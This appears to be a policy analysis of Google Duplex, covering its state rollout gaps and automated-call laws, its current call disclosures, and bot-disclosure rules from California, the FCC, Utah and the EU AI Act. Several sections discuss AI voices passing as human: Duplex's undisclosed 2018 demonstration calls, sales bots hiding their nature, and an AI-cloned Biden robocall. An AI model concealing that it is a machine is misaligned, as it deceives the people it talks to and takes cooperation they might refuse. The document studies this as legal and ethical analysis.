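Google brought Duplex to all-party states early in its rollout, which suggests that recording consent was not its main legal obstacle. The first four cities were Atlanta, New York, Phoenix and San Francisco, the last of which is in California, an all-party state. In March 2019, *Book a table with the Google Assistant across the country* (Huffman, 2019) announced an expansion to 43 states. SlashGear's *Google Duplex Now Lets You Book Restaurants In More US States* lists them, and they include all but one, Montana, of the twelve states that Voicebot had expected Google to avoid.

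Inverse, a news site, blamed laws against recording without consent for all seven gaps, citing Google's remarks to The Verge. But in the statement The Verge printed, Google said only that it wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws". *Google's AI Assistant Wants to Make Restaurant Reservations For You* (Newcomb, 2019) quotes the same words from an email.

A better explanation is automated-call laws, which restrict calls placed by machines or using artificial voices. This is an inference, since Google did not name the laws it meant, and it is strongest for Texas. In June 2018 Fox told The Verge that Google did not yet have the "permitting for Texas". The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Automatic Dial Announcing Devices (ADADs)* requires anyone who operates such a device to have a permit and renew it every year. The Texas Utilities Code's *§ 55.121. Definitions* covers machines that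 deliver a "synthesized voice message" without a live operator, and it counts any unsolicited call as solicitation.

Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Prerecorded or Synthesized Voice Messages* (2023) and the Indiana Code's *Regulation of Automatic Dialing Machines* (2013) both require the subscriber's consent in advance, or a live operator who obtains it before the machine's message. Duplex's spoken notice could not meet that requirement because the machine itself gave the notice. Indiana, however, exempts calls to subscribers with whom the caller has a current business relationship, which might cover a restaurant that manages its listing through Google.

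The laws of Montana, Nebraska and Louisiana fit Duplex less closely because they refer to "recorded messages", and Duplex composes its replies during the call. Nebraska PSC's *Autodialer Information* tells operators to register or get a permit. If Nebraska's law did apply, it would be awkward to obey because the state also asks for the message itself, which Duplex does not have in fixed form. Louisiana requires a permit and a $10,000 bond, according to Louisiana Laws' *Registration with the commission; bond* (2006).

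A later change to Duplex supports the inference. The Verge's *Google’s AI reservation service Duplex is now available in 49 states* reported in April 2021 that Google had added features, such as a call-back number for businesses, to make the service legal in some states, and had waited for others to change their laws. Texas Utilities Code's *Contents of Recorded Message* requires the caller's number within the first 30 seconds, and Louisiana requires a number that someone answers in person during business hours, whereas recording consent does not depend on a call-back number.

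An automated-call law can't be the whole explanation, though, because California also restricts machines that dial numbers and play prerecorded messages, and Duplex operated there from the start. Differences in the laws' wording, or in how Google read them, must have mattered.

Google filled most of the gaps in state coverage within months, according to 9to5Google, but some have since reopened. In July 2025 Google launched a broader service that phones businesses about prices and availability, but it left out five states, according to PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*. By April 2026 Google's help page listed the same five states as exceptions for appointment bookings too.

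| State missing in March 2019 | All-party consent for phone calls | Duplex bookings arrived | Automated bookings in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No | April 2019 | Yes |
| Indiana | No | May 2019 | No |
| Minnesota | No | May 2019 | No |
| Montana | Yes | May 2019 | No |
| Nebraska | No | May 2019 | No |
| Kentucky | No | Between May 2019 and April 2021 | Yes |
| Louisiana | No | Still missing in April 2021 | No |

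### What Google's calls say now

Duplex is still in use. Srinivasan (2025) wrote in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* that Duplex, with help from Google's Gemini models, powers "Let Google Call", a feature that phones shops to ask what they have in stock.

The openings have changed little since June 2018. Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* gives businesses examples of genuine calls. In one, the caller says it wants to update the opening hours on Google Maps, then adds, "This is an automated service, so this call is recorded". Another, about vegetarian dishes, also says that the call is automated and recorded. Neither example limits the recording notice to particular states, and "is recorded" is more definite than the 2018 wording, "may be recorded". As before, the caller then goes straight to its question. The page also warns that some calls come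 from a manual operator.

An employee can stop future calls by asking on the phone, and an owner can turn them off in the business's settings. The Associated Press reporter got a call back on an unrecorded line, but the help pages do not mention that option.

According to Google's page on calls to confirm business information, a live supervisor monitors these calls. In California, that monitoring could count as eavesdropping under section 632. Google could argue that an employee who agrees to be recorded must expect someone at the company to hear the recording, but the sample openings do not disclose that someone may be listening during the call.

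## What the episode meant for rules on AI that imitates people

Recording laws don't require a machine to disclose that it is one, so lawmakers have written separate rules for that. None of the American rules below that are now in force would clearly have required Duplex to tell a salon it was a machine. A European Union rule would require this for calls to people in the EU, but it has applied only since August 2026. There is little evidence that Duplex caused any of these rules.

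### What recording laws leave out

Duplex could call a salon in California, open with "this call is being recorded", ask for a haircut and pass for a person throughout. A receptionist who heard the notice and took the booking would probably have consented, making the recording lawful. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) would give her no grounds to complain about the imitation.

In the other call, the software turns the receptionist's words into text, discards the sound at once and gives no notice of any kind. The ban on recording does not apply if Kortz is right that such processing is not recording. If Monroe is right that it is, Google can comply by adding a sentence about recording. In both cases, the receptionist can still hang up believing that she spoke to a person.

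Consent to recording gives the person called some control over what happens to her words after the call. A bot disclosure affects how she phrases things during the call, how patient she is, and whether she wants to talk to a machine at all. Changing what the machine stores might remove the need for a recording notice, but she would still have the same reasons to want a bot disclosure.

### Four views on disclosure

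John Havens of the IEEE wanted the machine to identify itself at the start of a call, as Google eventually made it do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, partly agreed. EFF (2018) welcomed Google's promise to build in disclosure and thought a label might make sense for Duplex, because people could then adjust their responses. But it opposed a legal duty to label every bot, since people also use bots for satire, poetry and political speech.

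Google's first reported plan was to disclose that the caller was an AI only if the other person asked. This avoids an awkward opening and rules out an outright lie. But people ask only when something makes them suspicious, so the rule protects them less as the imitation improves. The waiter in Albany who asked whether his caller was a robot had seen "Google Assistant" on the caller ID. The staff in the demonstration calls had no such clue and never asked.

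The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci attacked Google both for not disclosing the bot and for adding "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line. A spoken notice would address only the first complaint. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan later proposed in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) that AI voices should pass through a ring modulator, the effect that gives film robots their metallic sound. A receptionist at a noisy hair salon who missed the spoken notice would still hear the effect later in the call. However, it would make every call sound worse, including those where nobody minds talking to a machine.

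In June 2018, John Gruber thought that a routine booking harmed nobody, although he called it disingenuous for Google to deny that it had meant to trick people. EFF similarly argued that mistaking a bot for a person is not by itself a harm that justifies compelled speech under the First Amendment, and that a legislature must identify a further harm, such as a manipulated election.

Gruber's argument is persuasive for a single call, in which the salon gets a real customer and the receptionist loses perhaps a minute. It is less persuasive if such calls become common, because a receptionist who cannot tell machines from people also cannot tell a harmless booking from an automated sales pitch until she is well into the call.

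### What disclosure costs

Google defended Duplex's natural voice on practical grounds, saying that people hung up on its unnatural early prototypes and that more calls succeeded as the voice improved. This is plausible, but Google published no controlled comparison, and the system's understanding of speech was presumably improving over the same period, which would also have made more calls succeed. Google's argument was also only about how the machine sounded, and a machine can sound natural while identifying itself as a machine, as Duplex did from June 2018.

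The best-known experiment on disclosure comes from telephone sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) used data on more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The company randomly assigned customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a human or a bot, and varied whether and when the bot said it was a bot.

Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as well as proficient human workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Disclosing later in the call reduced the drop in purchases.

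This result probably overstates how much disclosure hurts Duplex. A sales bot tries to sell the customer something, whereas Duplex brings the salon a customer, so the receptionist has a reason to put up with it. Google's experience also suggests this, since Duplex made over a million bookings by October 2020 even though Google kept disclosing. Nobody outside the company knows how many more it would have made without disclosure.

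The sales experiment also weakens Gruber's argument. If people behave so differently once they know they are talking to a machine, then that fact matters to them, and a company that withholds it gets cooperation that many of them would have refused. It is their decision whether to buy, even if their reaction is a prejudice against a competent machine.

Attitudes may have softened since 2019. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel reported an experiment in which a recruitment firm assigned about 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Of those given a choice, 78% knowingly picked the AI. But applicants want the job whoever interviews them, and the experiment did not compare a disclosed AI with a concealed one, so it can't replace the 2019 estimate.

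### California's bot law

State senator Robert Hertzberg introduced California's bot law, SB 1001, on 5 February 2018, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). That was three months before the Duplex demonstration, so Duplex could not have prompted the bill.

An early draft of California's SB 1001 came close to describing Duplex. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis for a hearing on 24 April, describes a draft that defined a bot as a machine or program designed to mimic a person so well that a reasonable person could not tell the difference. For audio, the bot's operator had to give a clearly audible disclosure at the beginning. But the draft covered only communication "online", meaning on public websites and apps, so it would probably not have applied to an ordinary phone call.

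The law that the governor signed on 28 September fit Duplex less well than the earlier version. It now defined a bot as an "automated online account" and still applied only to websites and apps. The definition did not cover a receptionist who spoke to Duplex by telephone, even though the booking arguably started in an app, where the user requested it.

Even if the law covered phone calls, Duplex would probably not break it. To break it, the operator must intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication, and must do so to encourage a sale or influence a vote. If Duplex hides that it is a bot but truthfully asks for a table at seven, it has not deceived the restaurant about the content. The law's definition of a bot also requires that "all or substantially all" of the account's actions not be a person's. ABTL (2019),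 an association of business trial lawyers, noted that an account might not meet this definition when a human takes over partway through, and human operators did take over some Duplex calls.

Hertzberg's explanations of the bill concerned social media. In June 2018, a month after the demonstration, he said in CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature, But Not Without Opposition* (2018) that he wanted Facebook to tell people when a computer was talking to them. In August, he gave three examples of the harm in Eaves's *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (2018): companies that inflate their follower counts before a sale, firms that sell fake followers, and bots that inflamed both sides of the gun debate after the Parkland school shooting. He did not mention Duplex, and he said that a bot answering questions on a web page was not the problem. After the signing,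 his office said in Quartz's *A New Law Means California’s Bots Have to Disclose They’re Not Human* that the law targeted deceptive commercial and political bots.

Hertzberg told Eaves that his only aim was for people to know when no human was on the other end. Taken literally, that would cover a call to a hair salon, but his bill did not, partly because of free-speech objections. By the April hearing, he had agreed to narrow the definition of a bot, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You* (2018) suggests that the later narrowing was meant to avoid a constitutional challenge.

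SB 1001 took effect on 1 July 2019 and is still in force. A bill to amend it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025. A newer measure stops large businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human, and CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) appears to list it among the statutes of 2026. The measure protects customers who contact a business, whereas Duplex contacts the business for a customer.

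### Artificial voices on the telephone

California's AB 2905 amended the state's law on machines that dial numbers and play prerecorded messages, so it does not cover conversational calls like Duplex's. *Public Utilities Code section 2874* requires a live person to speak before the message plays and ask whether the listener consents to hear it. Since January 2025, that person must also tell the listener if the message uses an artificial voice, defined as one that AI generates or significantly alters.

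*AB 2905* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill of that number, warned that the bill did not address scammers who use AI to engage with someone in real time, because the machines it regulates play prerecorded messages by definition. Google had demonstrated this real-time capability six years earlier with Duplex, which has an artificial voice but plays no prerecorded message. The committee instead cited a January 2024 call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the state's primary. It conceded that the bill would not have stopped that call either, because the people behind it paid little attention to existing law.

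In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls nationally, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The effect on Duplex again depends on which phone the salon uses. The act requires prior consent for artificial-voice calls to homes (FCC, 2024) and also restricts such calls to cellphones. A salon's business landline falls outside the consent rule, but a hairdresser who takes bookings on her own cellphone could argue that Google needed her permission before Duplex called.

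The consent requirement still doesn't oblige a bot to disclose that it is one. Federal rules require a call with an artificial voice to state at the beginning which person or company is responsible for it, so "I'm calling from Google" would be enough. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the agency's rules don't require any statement about the technology behind the voice.

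In that August 2024 document, the FCC proposed to change this by requiring anyone using an AI-generated voice to disclose it clearly at the beginning of each call. The proposed definition covers outbound calls that use machine learning or other computation to process language and produce speech, which plainly includes Duplex. The FCC also asked whether a special tone should accompany the disclosure and whether some uses should be exempt, so an exemption for bookings was possible.

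The FCC does not appear to have adopted a final rule, and it has since turned to other matters. In October 2025 it proposed to simplify or drop several existing calling rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who’s Calling*. That December its chairman, Brendan Carr, said it would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, as Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. Such a standard could put state rules on what a machine says on the phone in doubt, even if it did not cover that subject itself. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) adopted a robocall proposal, which concerned a database of phone companies' anti-robocall filings.

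### Utah and the European Union

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, amended in 2025, resembles Google's first plan. It requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks. People in licensed professions must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk conversations. *AI Chatbot Disclosure Requirements* (DeCora, 2026) lists Utah among the states whose disclosure duties already apply to commercial bots. The law probably does not help a receptionist who answers a Duplex call, because it protects consumers from sellers, and she works for the seller.

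The European Union's rule fits Duplex far better. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to AI agents that carry out errands, and list "making bookings" first. The rule covers the person who answers the call even if she is not the system's user and is answering for a company.

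For phone calls, the Commission expects an explicit spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. This combines Havens's position with Google's first plan. The Commission treats a realistic voice as a reason disclosure is necessary, but does not adopt the objection to human-sounding voices. It regards a distinctive tone, like the earcon Speech Technology suggested, as helpful but insufficient alone.

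Under these guidelines, the riskier of Google's two scripts from June 2018 would be the one in which "the Google Assistant" called on behalf of a client, because the Commission considers a generic reference to an "assistant" too ambiguous on its own. The Commission also wants an agent to disclose the person it is acting for. The guidelines don't make clear whether "a client" is enough or the agent must give the restaurant a name.

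Article 50 makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission's guidelines limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt. The demonstration calls did not meet that standard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty to tell people that they are talking to AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July and delayed other parts of the AI Act. The only relief it gave under Article 50 was four extra months for existing systems to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

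A statement that satisfies Article 50 does not make a recording lawful. The Commission treats data protection notices as a separate obligation, so Duplex might need to give two notices in Europe, much as it does in California.

| Rule | Would it cover a Duplex booking call? | What the caller must disclose, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | No: websites and apps only | That it is a bot, where hiding this would serve a prohibited deception | In force since July 2019 |
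| California AB 2905 | No: prerecorded messages only | That the voice is artificial, in a live announcement before the message | In force since January 2025 |
| FCC rules on artificial voices | Yes, though the consent rule depends on the phone called | Who is calling, at the start | In force |
| FCC proposal of August 2024 | Yes | That the call uses AI, at the start | No final rule apparent |
| Utah's AI law | Probably not | That it is AI, when a consumer clearly asks | In force |
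| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, for calls to people in the EU | That it is AI, at the start and when asked | In force since 2 August 2026 |

### How far Duplex influenced the rules

Commentators quickly connected Duplex with bot laws. EFF opened its May 2018 criticism of SB 1001 with the demonstration and predicted that the uproar would bring more labeling proposals, but it attributed the bill itself to the Russian bots of the 2016 election and to commercial spambots. After SB 1001 passed, Davis Wright Tremaine used Duplex to illustrate a worry that disclosure rules might spread from social media to other AI systems.

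More proposals followed, but Duplex did not necessarily prompt them. The analysis of AB 2905 cites the Biden robocall and does not mention Duplex. Article 50 took effect eight years after the demonstration, when machines that talk like people were already common. Booking is also an obvious example of an errand for an AI agent, so EU officials could have chosen it without Duplex in mind.

The effect on Google is much easier to trace. Two days after the demonstration, the company responded to its critics by promising disclosure. By late June it had kept that promise in its press demonstrations, before any bot law required it to.
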